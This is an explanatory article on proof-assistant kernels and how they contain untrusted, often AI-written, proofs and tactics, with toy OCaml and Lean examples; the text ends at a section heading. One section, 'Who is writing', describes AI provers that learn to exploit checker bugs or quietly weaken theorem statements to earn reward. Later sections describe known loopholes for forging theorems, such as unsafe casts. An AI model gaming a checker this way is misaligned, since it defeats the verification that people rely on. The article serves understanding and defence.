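# Proof kernels and untrusted AI-written proofs, tactics and verifiers

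## What is a proof kernel, and what does it mean to contain AI-written proofs?

A proof assistant is software in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, so that a machine can check every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to verify theorems, and engineers use them to prove that a program or chip meets its specification, a formal statement of its requirements. Each proof assistant contains a comparatively small program, the kernel, that determines whether a proof is accepted. If the kernel is correct, mistakes in most of the surrounding software can't cause the proof assistant to accept a false theorem.

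The computer scientist Robin Milner developed this design in Edinburgh in the 1970s. As Paulson recounts in *Computational Logic* (2017), Milner's earlier proof checker had required users to supply long runs of obvious steps, and the stored proofs took up too much memory. His new system, Edinburgh LCF, let users write programs to handle the repetitive steps. Only the kernel could create theorems, so a user's program might fail to find a proof but could not, "however faulty", make the system accept an invalid one.

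Milner's users wrote those programs themselves. Today AI systems write many of the proofs that reach a proof assistant, and some of the programs, in quantities too large for anyone to read. Containing this work means taking it from an author we have no particular reason to trust while limiting its effects.

### From source text to accepted theorem

Take the statement that adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged. In Lean, the theorem and its proof fit on two lines:

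```
theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The word `by` introduces a tactic, a program that tries to build a proof of a given goal. The tactic here is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity". Whether a person or an AI system wrote these two lines, nobody has to trust the proposed proof.

Lean's elaborator turns what a user writes into full formal terms. The source text leaves much unstated, such as which operation the plus sign stands for and what sort of number 0 is. The elaborator fills this in and produces something like "for all n of type Nat, Equal(add(n, 0), n)". Lean's developers wrote the elaborator, and users can extend it. A mistake in it should not make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the result afterwards. But a mistake can produce a different statement from the one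 the user intended, and the kernel then checks that statement instead.

Next the tactic runs. `rfl` comes with Lean, but anyone can write a tactic, and some are enormous. The developers of Lean describe one called `grind` as a set of cooperating solvers for equations, integer arithmetic and case analysis. Tactics belong to a wider class, metaprograms, which covers any program that runs inside the proof assistant and produces or alters statements, definitions or proofs. Users need not trust the tactic either. For this theorem it returns a proof term, a complete proof stored as data:

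```
fun n => Eq.refl n
```

This function takes a number n and returns a proof that n equals n. In logics of this sort, as Paulson explains, proving a proposition means giving an element of the corresponding type, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type.

The kernel then checks the term. Lean's reference kernel is a C++ program written by Lean's developers, and users do have to trust it. It works out that the term proves n = n for every n. The theorem states that n + 0 = n for every n, so the kernel unfolds the definition of addition, which has two clauses: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. The first clause turns n + 0 into n, the two statements match, and the kernel accepts the theorem. If the user had claimed n + 1 = n and a broken tactic had returned the same term, unfolding would have left n + 1 on one side and n on the other, and the kernel would have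 rejected the proof.

The mirror image, 0 + n = n, looks no harder, but the definition alone does not settle it, because both clauses go by the number on the right of the plus sign. The proof needs induction: show the statement for 0, then show that it carries over from each n to n + 1. A tactic that finds the induction passes a longer term to the kernel, which checks it by the same rules and needs no record of how the tactic got there. (Isabelle and HOL Light reach a similar separation with a protected data type for theorems, usually without storing the proof at all.)

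### Soundness, and everything it rests on

A checker is sound if every statement it accepts follows from the axioms, the statements that the system takes as true without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, including the axiom of choice, on top of the rules of the logic. Users can add their own axioms, and Lean can list the axioms a given theorem depends on. The keyword `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, works by adding an axiom, so it shows up in this list.

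A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and a single one can be enough to make every verdict worthless. Bertrand Russell's paradox in early set theory shows why. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Paulson notes that in a formal language with strict rules, both statements become provable, and basic logic then yields every other statement from that contradiction. Proof assistants have a statement called False, which a sound system cannot prove from consistent axioms. People who find a soundness bug usually demonstrate it by proving False, from which they could also prove that n + 1 = n or that a given program is free of errors.

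The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be valid. It includes the kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel into machine code, the operating system and the processor. It is larger when the theorem is about software that somebody will run. Lean's developers give the example of SampCert, a library of random samplers that Amazon's cloud service uses to protect privacy in data analysis. Its proofs are in Lean, but a custom program extracts the code that runs, so the trusted computing base also includes that program.

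### Why checking is simpler than finding

Alan Turing's work showed that no automatic procedure can decide every statement about integer arithmetic, but checking a finished proof is a different task. For example, *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and determined for each pair whether one law implies the other. One law implies another exactly when a finite number of substitutions using the first law can turn the left side of the second into its right side. A checker can verify a given list of substitutions by comparing each line with the next, but no general method can determine whether such a list exists.

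The project settled all 22,028,942 implications, and Lean checked every answer. The hardest one, a refutation, took several months to establish and formalize, and its Lean proof was just over 4,000 lines long. Contributions came from many volunteers and from automated provers. Bolan and colleagues point out that earlier crowdsourced projects in mathematics relied on human moderators to review contributions, which could not have worked for twenty million statements.

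A kernel therefore needs no strategy or search, only code for each rule of inference and for comparing terms, so it can be short. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines of the programming language OCaml. Lean's logic is richer and its kernel larger, on the order of several thousand lines of C++. Far more Lean code lies outside the kernel. Lean's developers count over 270,000 theorems by more than 750 contributors in the main mathematical library, Mathlib. Lean Pool, a separate collection on Lean's package index, Reservoir, holds 900,009 lines from 129 projects. Paulson explains that an error in the code of a tactic, which is outside the kernel, may stop a user from obtaining a theorem, while an error in the code of an inference rule may let the system assert something false.

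Even when checking a proof is simple, it can take a long time, and the proof can be very large. Paulson cites Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann's computer proof of an open problem in combinatorics, which takes up 200 terabytes. People have to rely on a checker to go through a file that large because they can't do it themselves.

### How much proof AI systems now write

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, totaling 249 pages according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. A claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion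 that had been open for roughly 90 years, followed on 8 September. OpenAI released a Lean formalization with the write-up, and Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem and that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The largest release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean formalizations along with the papers, but these cover only part of the release. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 manuscripts, a little over a fifth, were verified in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports about 42% of the "main results". If those are the 372 families into which OpenAI sorted the manuscripts,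 42% is about 156, so the two figures may well describe much the same proofs.

Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and had warned from the start that unverified results might contain errors. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and one verified in Lean. A reader of the verified manuscript can start from the formal statement and leave the steps of the argument to the kernel, but somebody has to follow the argument in the other twenty-nine.

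### What could go wrong

An AI system that submits a proof could bring about three quite different things, and a kernel bears on them very unequally.

An AI-written proof could get a false theorem accepted only if the kernel or another part of the trusted computing base failed. The whole design is meant to make such failures rare, but AI systems found several soundness bugs in 2026.

An AI could get a true theorem accepted that is not the one anybody wanted, and a kernel that works perfectly would not catch this. Suppose a file defined the plus sign as the operation that always returns its first number. The kernel would correctly accept the theorem n + 0 = n, but the theorem would have nothing to do with addition. Real cases are harder to spot. Lean's developers report that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem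 they display is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, as long as the data fits the permitted output size. That is a sensible thing to prove, but two functions that just copied their input would satisfy it too. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which is a different kind of evidence. Paulson calls it a misconception that formal proof removes the need for testing.

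The same gap exists in pure mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI uses Lean to judge AI solutions to a benchmark of 68 problems, but notes that this works only if the problems have been formalized correctly. Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing Google collection, and an AI system wrote the other eighteen. Epoch AI's staff say they are not Lean experts and warn that errors may remain. A theorem can also be exactly what its author meant and still be useless. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example of 17 + 18 = 35, which Lean will certify.

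Finally, the submitted code could act on the machine that runs it. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which Lean has to run to obtain the proof term that the kernel checks. Unless something outside Lean prevents it, a metaprogram can read and write files or start other programs before the kernel receives anything, and rejecting the proof later does not undo those actions.

This distinction helps in judging the promises that projects make. One small project on Reservoir has the kernel re-check every contribution and concludes that "a careless or even adversarial agent cannot poison the library". This is right about false theorems as long as the trusted computing base works correctly. But re-checking doesn't rule out misleading definitions, which the kernel will accept if they are well formed, or protect the server that does the re-checking, since it runs the contributor's code. People who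 read every contribution might catch a misleading definition, but Lean Pool has replaced such review with automatic style checks and the judgment of language models so that it can grow faster.

### Who is writing

How much each of these dangers matters depends on the author, and "untrusted" covers authors of very different kinds.

Some AI authors simply make mistakes. The sign error in OpenAI's October release is typical. Kernels work best against this kind of error, because a slip in an argument almost never happens to trigger a flaw in the checker. These authors can still formalize the wrong statement by accident, and probably do so far more often than they hit a soundness bug.

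Training can teach an AI system to pass the checker without proving the intended theorem. Developers often train AI systems to prove theorems by rewarding them whenever the checker accepts an attempt. This reinforces whatever led to acceptance, which is usually a valid proof. But exploiting a flaw in the checker earns the same reward, and so does quietly weakening the theorem statement, if the system is allowed to write its own. This can happen without any intent to deceive. When a system makes a great many attempts and its reward depends only on the checker's verdict, it may quickly find a bug that no human user would have met in years.

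An author that intends harm, whether a person directing an AI system or an AI system with harmful aims of its own, has less need for the kernel to accept a proof. It can attach a destructive metaprogram to a valid proof, or to no proof at all. It can also write a definition that looks right but is wrong, and let the kernel certify whatever follows from it. The person who receives the file often can't tell whether the author intended harm. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof term regardless, but the author's intent matters a great deal when deciding who should read the statement and which machine should run the code.

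## How do proof assistants stop a tactic from forging a theorem?

A tactic can be any program, and its author may be careless, hostile or an AI system. Proof assistants prevent a tactic from forging a theorem in two main ways. In the LCF design, named after Milner's Edinburgh LCF, a theorem is a value of a protected data type, and only the kernel's inference rules can create one. In the proof-term design, which Rocq and Lean use, the tactic produces a complete proof as data and the kernel checks it.

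### The theorem type

Here is a complete kernel for a tiny logic that has only one kind of statement, "n is even". It is in OCaml, the language of HOL Light:

```
module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val zero    : thm
  val add_two : thm -> thm
  val add     : thm -> thm -> thm
  val number  : thm -> int
end = struct
  type thm = Even of int
  let zero = Even 0
  let add_two (Even n) = Even (n + 2)
  let add (Even m) (Even n) = Even (m + n)
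  let number (Even n) = n
end
```

Code outside the kernel can see only the part between `sig` and the first `end`. That part declares a theorem type, `thm`, without revealing what a `thm` contains. The constant `zero` is an axiom stating that 0 is even. The rule `add_two` takes a theorem that n is even and returns the theorem that n + 2 is even. The rule `add` takes theorems that two numbers are even and returns the theorem that their sum is even. The function `number` returns the number a theorem is about. The kernel represents a theorem as an integer with the label `Even`, but code outside the kernel has no access to that label, so a program that tries to write `Even 9` won't compile.

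HOL Light's kernel has the same structure but is larger. Each theorem consists of a list of assumptions and a conclusion, and the kernel has ten primitive rules. One of them takes the theorems p = q and p and returns the theorem q.

This design also solved the memory problem of Milner's earlier system, Stanford LCF. Paulson recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that its computer could address little more than one megabyte, which dozens of researchers shared. The new system performs each proof step and then keeps only the resulting theorem. Mike Gordon, who worked with Milner, compared it to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps of a proof to make room for later ones. Discarding the steps is safe because the theorem type ensures that only a proof step can produce a theorem. Gordon, Milner and Christopher Wadsworth wrote of theorems in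 the 1979 Edinburgh LCF manual that "only inferences can compute such values" (quoted in Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants*, 2025).

### What a tactic returns

People usually look for a proof backwards, from the goal to simpler goals that would be enough to establish it. A tactic in the LCF design automates one such step. It takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals, together with a function that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. Edinburgh LCF also introduced tacticals, operators for combining tactics into larger ones.

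A tactic for the toy logic fits on one line:

```
let halve n = ([n / 2; n / 2], fun [a; b] -> Kernel.add a b)
```

The idea is to prove that n is even by proving twice that half of n is even, then adding the results. This method is flawed, and the code makes it worse because OCaml's integer division drops the remainder.

Suppose the goal is "12 is even". The tactic returns the subgoal "6 is even" twice. The user proves that 6 is even by starting from `zero` and applying `add_two` three times, and the function adds the two theorems to produce the theorem that 12 is even. If the goal is "10 is even", both subgoals are "5 is even", which is false, so the tactic is useless for this goal even though 10 is even.

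If the goal is to prove that 9 is even, the tactic halves 9, drops the remainder, and produces two subgoals, each stating that 4 is even. Once the user proves both, the function passes the two theorems to `add`, which returns the theorem that 8 is even. This theorem is true, but it doesn't match the original goal, which was false.

Proof assistants therefore compare the returned theorem with the original goal before they report success. Without this comparison, a proof assistant could store a true theorem under a misleading name, but it still would not contain a false theorem. A hostile author can do no more here than a careless one. The function can crash, run forever or return an unrelated theorem, but it can return a theorem about 9 only if the kernel has produced one.

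### Why every theorem is derivable

We can prove by induction over the run of the program that this always works. The claim is that every value of type `thm` in memory is about an even number. At the start, the only such value is `zero`, and 0 is even. Suppose the claim holds at some moment and the program creates a new theorem. Only `add_two` and `add` can create one, and they take only existing theorems, which are about even numbers. Adding 2 to an even number or adding two even numbers gives an even number, so the claim still holds.

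The same argument applies to a real logic, with "follows from the axioms by the rules of inference" in place of "is about an even number". It doesn't depend on what the tactic was trying to do, or on how long or convoluted the tactic is, so a user can run a tactic without reading it.

But the argument depends on three assumptions. The kernel's rules must be correct. The host language, in which the kernel and the tactics run, must enforce its types, so that no program can pass off an integer as a theorem. And the kernel's interface must prevent outside code from making or altering a theorem except through the rules. Real systems have had problems with all three.

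### Definitions, axioms and oracles

A kernel's rules cover definitions as well as inferences, and definitions are easy to get wrong. Isabelle once let the membership of a new type depend on a constant whose own definition depended on how many members the type had. This circularity resembles Russell's paradox, and it led to a proof of False. Tobias Nipkow, in a mailing-list discussion with Isabelle's lead developer, Makarius Wenzel, wrote that nobody needed such definitions, that a fix ruling out the cycles had been proposed, with code, a year earlier, and that certification agencies had begun to worry. Isabelle's developers later added a check for cycles that run through types.

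Some functions in a kernel's interface are designed to create theorems without proof. HOL Light has one that takes any statement and returns it as an axiom. Mathematicians need such a function, but a tactic is ordinary OCaml code and can call it too. The induction therefore shows only that every theorem follows from the axioms added so far. HOL Light keeps a list of these axioms, but a user who never checks the list could miss that a tactic has added "9 is even".

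Isabelle also has oracles, which are functions whose output becomes a theorem without any inference by the kernel. Developers use them mostly for speed. One example is normalization by evaluation, which simplifies an expression by running it as a program. A kernel could derive that reversing the list [a, b, c] gives [c, b, a] by applying the defining equations of list reversal one at a time. Isabelle's evaluator (*src/Tools/nbe.ML*, Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, 2025) instead translates the expression into a program in the language ML, compiles and runs it, and translates the result back into logic. It then submits the equation between the original expression and the result as an oracle theorem. An error in any of these steps can produce a false theorem, because the kernel does not check the equation.

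This happened in 2025, and Isabelle's developers had to fix a soundness bug in the evaluator. The fault appears to have involved polymorphic constants, where one name stands for different values at different types. For example, the number of elements of a type is 2 for truth values and 256 for bytes. An evaluator that failed to distinguish the types could treat these as the same number and return 2 = 256 as a theorem. The source as of July 2025 attaches type arguments to each constant and compares them along with the name.

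Aehlig and Nipkow (2025) had already proved the method correct in Isabelle itself. In *Normalization by Evaluation*, they model the evaluator and prove that any result it returns is equivalent to the input. Constants in their model have a name and arguments but no types, so the theorem holds for this simplified evaluator but doesn't rule out confusion between types in the more complicated one that people ran.

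Isabelle records which oracles a theorem depends on, so users can look them up. This helps only if the surrounding tools act on the record. Isabelle lets users skip a proof with `sorry`, as Lean does, but a batch build should reject any file that uses it. According to the release notes for Isabelle2025-2, the previous version treated the commands in a build as if a person were typing them, so it accepted skipped proofs even though the kernel was working correctly.

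Lean's `native_decide` tactic closely resembles Isabelle's evaluator. It settles a question by compiling a program and running it, and the resulting theorem depends on an additional axiom that the compiled program gave the right answer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a sample list of axioms in which this one appears after the three usual ones, and warns that the user must then also trust the compiler. Anyone who reads a theorem's list of axioms can see this one and reject the proof.

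### Loopholes in the host language

OCaml has a function that can relabel a value as any type. Its developers provide it for rare low-level work and discourage other uses, but any OCaml program can call it. Code outside HOL Light's kernel can therefore use it to present an ordinary value as a theorem. This breaks the induction, which relies on no other operation yielding a new `thm`.

HOL Light had a different problem, which involved strings. Its theorems contain the names of constants, which are strings, and the kernel's interface let other code read these names. Until 2017, OCaml by default let any program that held a string change its letters in place. A program could therefore get a name that occurred in a theorem and overwrite it, which changed what the theorem stated after the kernel had proved it. This broke none of OCaml's type rules. The abstraction leaked because the kernel's interface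 exposed a changeable part of a finished theorem. OCaml strings are now unchangeable by default, although the unsafe relabelling function is still there.

A mistaken tactic is very unlikely to do either of these things by accident, but an author that searches for whatever makes the checker report success may well find them. Running the same check again offers no protection, because an unsafe cast works the same way every time. Repetition does help against random faults. Replying on the Isabelle mailing list to Paulson's remark about hardware faults and cosmic rays, Ken Kubota points out that repeating a check on independent systems makes such errors exponentially less likely.

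Type safety is also hard to achieve. A commenter on Hacker News notes that even Rust, prized for its safety, has a gap in its type system that lets supposedly safe code access arbitrary memory. The kernel also depends on more code than the file that contains its rules. Replying to a question from Talia Ringer, Paulson identified the file `thm.ML` as Isabelle's kernel, but said the kernel also includes everything that comes before that file, with "tonnes of basic library code" for syntax and even concurrency.

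One way out is to stop relying on the host language. Mulligan (2023) presents Supervisionary, a proof checker for higher-order logic with the structure of an operating system. The kernel runs with more privilege than the tactics do. A tactic never holds a theorem, only a handle, which is a reference to an object in the kernel's keeping, and it has to ask for each inference through a small set of system calls. Because the boundary no longer depends on a compiler's type checker, the author of a tactic can use any programming language, including an unsafe one. (A quite different idea is to give the tactics themselves more informative types, so that a compiler catches mistakes like the one in `halve`.)

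Even with all these measures, a theorem in memory may be sound while the code that prints it shows the reader something else. In 2022, Paulson gave the example of a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how the proof assistant reads and displays formulas. He thought that designing a proof assistant against such a person "smacks of paranoia", though he granted that many people felt that way. At the time, AI systems wrote very little of the code that proof assistants run.

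### Proofs as data

The proof-term design goes back to Automath, a language for writing mathematics that the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began developing in the late 1960s. In this design, tactics produce terms rather than theorems, and the kernel must check a term before the system accepts it as a proof. The system therefore doesn't need to keep tactics away from a protected type.

Take the statement that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. A Lean user might prove it like this:

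```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

Each line runs a tactic, and each tactic fills in part of a term. Writing ?1, ?2 and so on for the gaps, the construction goes as follows:

| Script | Still to prove | Term so far |
|---|---|---|
| start | p ∧ q → q ∧ p | ?1 |
| `intro h` | q ∧ p, given a proof h of p ∧ q | fun h => ?2 |
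| `constructor` | q, and separately p | fun h => And.intro ?3 ?4 |
| `exact h.right` | p | fun h => And.intro h.right ?4 |
| `exact h.left` | nothing | fun h => And.intro h.right h.left |

Like the function in the LCF design, the unfinished term records how to assemble a proof of the goal from proofs of the subgoals.

The kernel receives only the last entry in the right-hand column. This entry is a function that takes an argument h of type p ∧ q, so `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p. `And.intro` takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof of their conjunction, in the same order, so the body of the function proves q ∧ p. The whole function turns a proof of p ∧ q into a proof of q ∧ p, as the theorem requires, so the kernel accepts it.

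Now suppose a faulty tactic had confused left and right and built `And.intro h.left h.right`. This term is a valid proof that p ∧ q implies p ∧ q. The kernel works out its type, compares it with the stated theorem, finds p where the theorem has q, and rejects the term. As with `halve`, the faulty program produced a proof of a different statement from the one it was meant to prove.

Since the finished proof is data, anyone can check it elsewhere. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk named this property the de Bruijn criterion. Their definition, as Paulson quotes it, requires "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". A sceptic who distrusts the tactics, the computer that ran them and the people who built the proof assistant can write their own checker and then have to trust only that checker and the logic.

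In Lean, tactics and the kernel normally run in the same process, so a metaprogram may be able to write directly to Lean's record of accepted theorems. It cannot tamper with a checker that runs in a separate process and reads the terms from a file.

A checker can still fail because of its host language. Metamath is a proof system whose databases contain every proof in full, and its rules are so simple that many people have written checkers for it. The original checker, metamath-exe, is a C program. In *A curious bug in metamath-exe verification*, House (2025) found that it lacked an overflow check, a flaw in the program rather than in Metamath's logic, and constructed a file in which it validated a proof of an arbitrary statement.

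### Evidence, memory and a second check

An LCF system produces a theorem but no certificate that another program could check, so a sceptic, as Paulson puts it, "must trust this kernel". A Hacker News commenter objects that LCF users don't really throw their proofs away, since the scripts remain in the files. Anyone can run those scripts again, but only in a proof assistant that has the tactics they use. Running them again also uses the same kernel, so it would repeat any error the kernel made.

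A proof term spells out every step in the basic vocabulary of the logic, so a checker can verify it without running any tactics. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a recent example, written in Vow, a young programming language for AI agents. The checker reads proofs that Lean has exported to a file, and it accepts all 54,475 declarations in a basic part of Lean's library. It gives no verdict when it meets a feature it does not yet support.

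Storing all this evidence takes memory. Barendregt and Wiedijk had in mind proofs of several megabytes, which Milner's machine could not have held. Memory has grown enormously since then, but Paulson observes that proofs have grown as fast, and that Rocq users have numerous tricks for keeping their proof terms small. He needs his own 32-gigabyte computer to run six automatic provers at once alongside Isabelle, rather than to store proofs.

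Defenders of Lean think that critics exaggerate the burden of keeping proof terms. In April 2026 the commenter nrds responded to an essay that described Lean as holding on to massive terms it didn't need. According to nrds, Milner's blackboard analogy applies to Lean too. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs refer to it by name, and the kernel has little reason to look inside the old term again. So the kernel doesn't need room for a single proof that contains every earlier proof in full. Lean does still write each term to disk, because other checkers need to read it.

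The two designs differ less in practice than in theory. Isabelle can record proof terms if the user asks, and people have exported proofs from HOL Light so that other proof assistants can check them. Most users leave proof recording off because it slows the system down.

Paulson also wants a third thing, a script that people can read. A mathematician who doesn't trust computers won't trust an independent checker either, since it is "still a great heap of computer code". A legible script, with its intermediate claims written out, lets such a reader follow the argument directly. It can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps of the proof won't go the way the reader expects. Legibility is the only one of these benefits that neither kind of kernel provides, and it is the first to be lost when an AI system writes tens of thousands of lines.

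### How much should a kernel contain?

Lean's kernel is many times as long as HOL Light's. ammkrn's *What is the kernel?* lists the main components of Lean's: representations of names, expressions, levels of types and several kinds of declaration, a record of what the kernel has accepted, and the functions that work on all of these. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson asked whether the kernel needs so much. He wrote it after Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, because a check on inductive types was missing.

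A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. The standard example is the natural numbers, where zero is a number and every number has a successor. When a Lean user declares such a type, the kernel generates a recursor, a constant that supports proofs by induction and definitions by recursion. Carneiro (2025) gives the rules for the natural numbers. Applied to zero, the recursor returns a given starting value. Applied to the successor of n, it applies a given step function to n and the value already computed for n.

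The kernel has to restrict a type's constructors, which are the ways to build its elements. Carneiro gives the example of a type T with a constructor that turns every function from T to a two-element type into an element of T. Each such function picks out a subset of T, the elements it sends to the first value, so T would have a separate element for each of its subsets. This contradicts Cantor's theorem that every collection has more subsets than elements. Lean's kernel prevents this by requiring strict positivity, which forbids the new type from appearing to the left of an arrow in the type of a constructor's argument. The check is harder for nested inductive types, where the new type occurs inside another type, as in a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. The missing check in the Collatz case concerned nested types.

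HOL Light and Isabelle have no inductive types in their kernels. A program outside the kernel builds each one. It picks out a suitable subset of an existing type, makes that subset a new type, and proves through the kernel that induction and recursion work for it. If the program's author forgets to check for strict positivity and a user asks for Carneiro's type, the definition fails because the construction requires a theorem that Cantor's theorem contradicts. The same omission in Lean would be a soundness bug.

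The main argument for small kernels is that they help stop tactics from forging theorems. Paulson links large kernels to the proof-term design. A Hacker News reader quotes him as writing that only the systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel".

The readers who answered him mostly defended the large kernels on practical grounds. One argues that a system that keeps its proofs must stop them from becoming "stupidly huge", and that Lean and Rocq do this with built-in evaluation. HOL Light's kernel has almost no built-in computation beyond substituting an argument into a function, so a thousand-step calculation requires thousands of inferences. This is practical because HOL Light doesn't store them. Lean's terms would be enormous if they recorded every calculation step, so its kernel evaluates recursive functions itself. It therefore also has to contain the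 code for defining those functions and ensuring that they terminate. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in Coq in 2005, relied on this kind of evaluation to check a very large number of cases.

The same reader adds that users of Rocq and Lean want their proofs to contain programs they can run. Another commenter, who is developing the proof assistant Practal, doubts that anyone really extracts programs from proofs, and points out that Isabelle exports runnable programs without any proof objects. CompCert, a verified C compiler, is a partial counterexample, since it is mostly a Rocq program that its developers translate into OCaml and run. But they run mostly definitions rather than proofs of theorems, and Isabelle can export definitions too. The wish to run programs therefore seems a weaker reason for a large kernel than the size of proofs.

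Paulson wants a small kernel because users then have to trust much less of the code, though the total amount may well be the same. Someone else's remark that every proof assistant has to do all this logic somewhere, "whether you call it a kernel or not", misses this point.

Lean's history partly supports Paulson. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a type checker for Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. To improve performance, Lean 4's developers extended that kernel with arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in field extraction for records. These extensions introduced some soundness bugs. *Lean4Lean* also cites a proof that Lean's logic is consistent if a somewhat strengthened version of standard set theory is, so the bugs were in the code rather than in the rules it was meant to implement. But Lean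 3's kernel also had ordinary inductive types, apparently without harm, so this history is stronger evidence against adding features for speed than against inductive types as such.

Keeping features out of the kernel does not remove the demand for speed. Isabelle's developers left fast evaluation out of their kernel but supplied it as an oracle, which is where the 2025 bug was. The developer of Practal proposes avoiding this choice by starting with a very simple kernel and letting users add a faster procedure once they have proved that it gives only correct results. Aehlig and Nipkow's work on the evaluator shows that this would be demanding, since the proof would have to cover the code that actually runs, including types.

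Until somebody does this at scale, the oracle has at least one advantage over a feature in the kernel. Isabelle records which theorems used the evaluator, so a user who hears of a bug in it can find the theorems that might be affected. Lean's list of axioms doesn't show which theorems rely on nested inductive types, because features of the kernel count as part of the logic.

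## What do types on the tactics themselves add?

The tactic `halve` from the toy logic takes a number and returns two subgoals, together with a function that combines their theorems. OCaml gives it this type:

```
int -> int list * (Kernel.thm list -> Kernel.thm)
```

The type guarantees that the function returns a theorem, but not which one. A tactic that ignored its input and always produced the theorem that 0 is even would have the same type. The mistake in `halve` therefore shows up only when someone runs the tactic on an odd number.

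Some languages have types that specify the statement a tactic proves. The type of `halve` would be "given n, return a proof that n is even, or fail". Combining two proofs that n/2 is even gives a proof that n/2 + n/2 is even, but that sum isn't always n because the division drops the remainder. The type checker would reject `halve` before anybody ran it, because the type requires a proof about n, not n/2 + n/2. The author would have to add a test that the two numbers are equal for `halve` to pass.

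Types like this can help a tactic's author find mistakes earlier, while the kernel still checks every proof. They can also replace the kernel's check. If a tactic's type guarantees that it returns only proofs of the stated theorem, the system could accept its result without building the proof. An error in the type system can then let a false theorem through, whereas it does little harm if the kernel still checks every proof.

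### A small tactic with and without types

Lean represents every formal term, whether a number, a statement or a proof, as a value of one data type, `Expr`. This function builds a proof of q ∧ p from a proof h of p ∧ q:

```
def swapRaw (p q h : Expr) : Expr :=
  mkApp4 (mkConst ``And.intro) q p
    (mkApp3 (mkConst ``And.right) p q h)
    (mkApp3 (mkConst ``And.left) p q h)
```

`mkApp3` and `mkApp4` apply a function to three or four arguments. `And.intro` takes four, namely two statements and a proof of each.

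The Lean library Qq adds types to such expressions. In Qq, `Q(α)` stands for an expression of type α, and `q(...)` turns ordinary Lean notation into an expression, with a dollar sign wherever the author inserts an existing one:

```
def swapTyped {p q : Q(Prop)} (h : Q($p ∧ $q)) : Q($q ∧ $p) :=
  q(And.intro (And.right $h) (And.left $h))
```

If the author confuses `And.left` with `And.right`, Lean still compiles the untyped version, because every piece is an `Expr` either way. The faulty function may even pass some tests, since it works whenever p and q are the same statement. In the typed version, p and q stand for arbitrary statements, so Lean reports the mismatch immediately.

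| Mistake | Untyped version | Typed version |
|---|---|---|
| The author confuses left and right | Kernel rejects the proof, if p and q differ | Lean rejects the definition |
| The author leaves out one of the two proofs | Kernel rejects the proof | Lean rejects the definition |
| A caller supplies a proof of p ∨ q | Kernel rejects the proof | Lean rejects the caller's code, if it uses types too |
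| The author wanted a different theorem | Nothing, if the proof fits the goal | Nothing, if the types match |

Gabriel Ebner introduced the library in 2021. *Yet another expression quotation package* (Ebner 2021) gives the example of a function that takes a list of expressions and builds the statement that they are all equal. An equation makes sense only between things of the same type, so the typed version of the function requires every expression in the list to have the same type.

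The types describe expressions, not the objects those expressions stand for. This matters in proofs by contradiction, where a tactic may have to handle expressions for objects that can't exist. The library's documentation, *Expression quotations for Lean 4*, includes a function that takes an expression for a natural number i below n and tries to prove that i is positive. If n is 0, no such i exists, but a proof may still assume one, and the function has to accept the expression for it.

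An author can get round these types without any special cast, because `Q(α)` is just another name for `Expr`. The documentation points out that the match between an expression and its declared type "is not enforced". Lean therefore accepts this definition, in which `True.intro` is the standard proof of the trivial statement True:

```
def fake : Q(False) := mkConst ``True.intro
```

If a tactic offered `fake` as a proof of False, the kernel would ignore the label, infer that the term proves True, and reject it. The library also lets authors declare without proof that two expressions are equal by computation, using a function that *Qq.Typ* lists as `unsafeIntro`. Authors who want more assurance can check an expression against its declared type at run time, and Mathlib has helper functions that infer a raw expression's type and attach the matching label.

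### Typed tactics in Rocq

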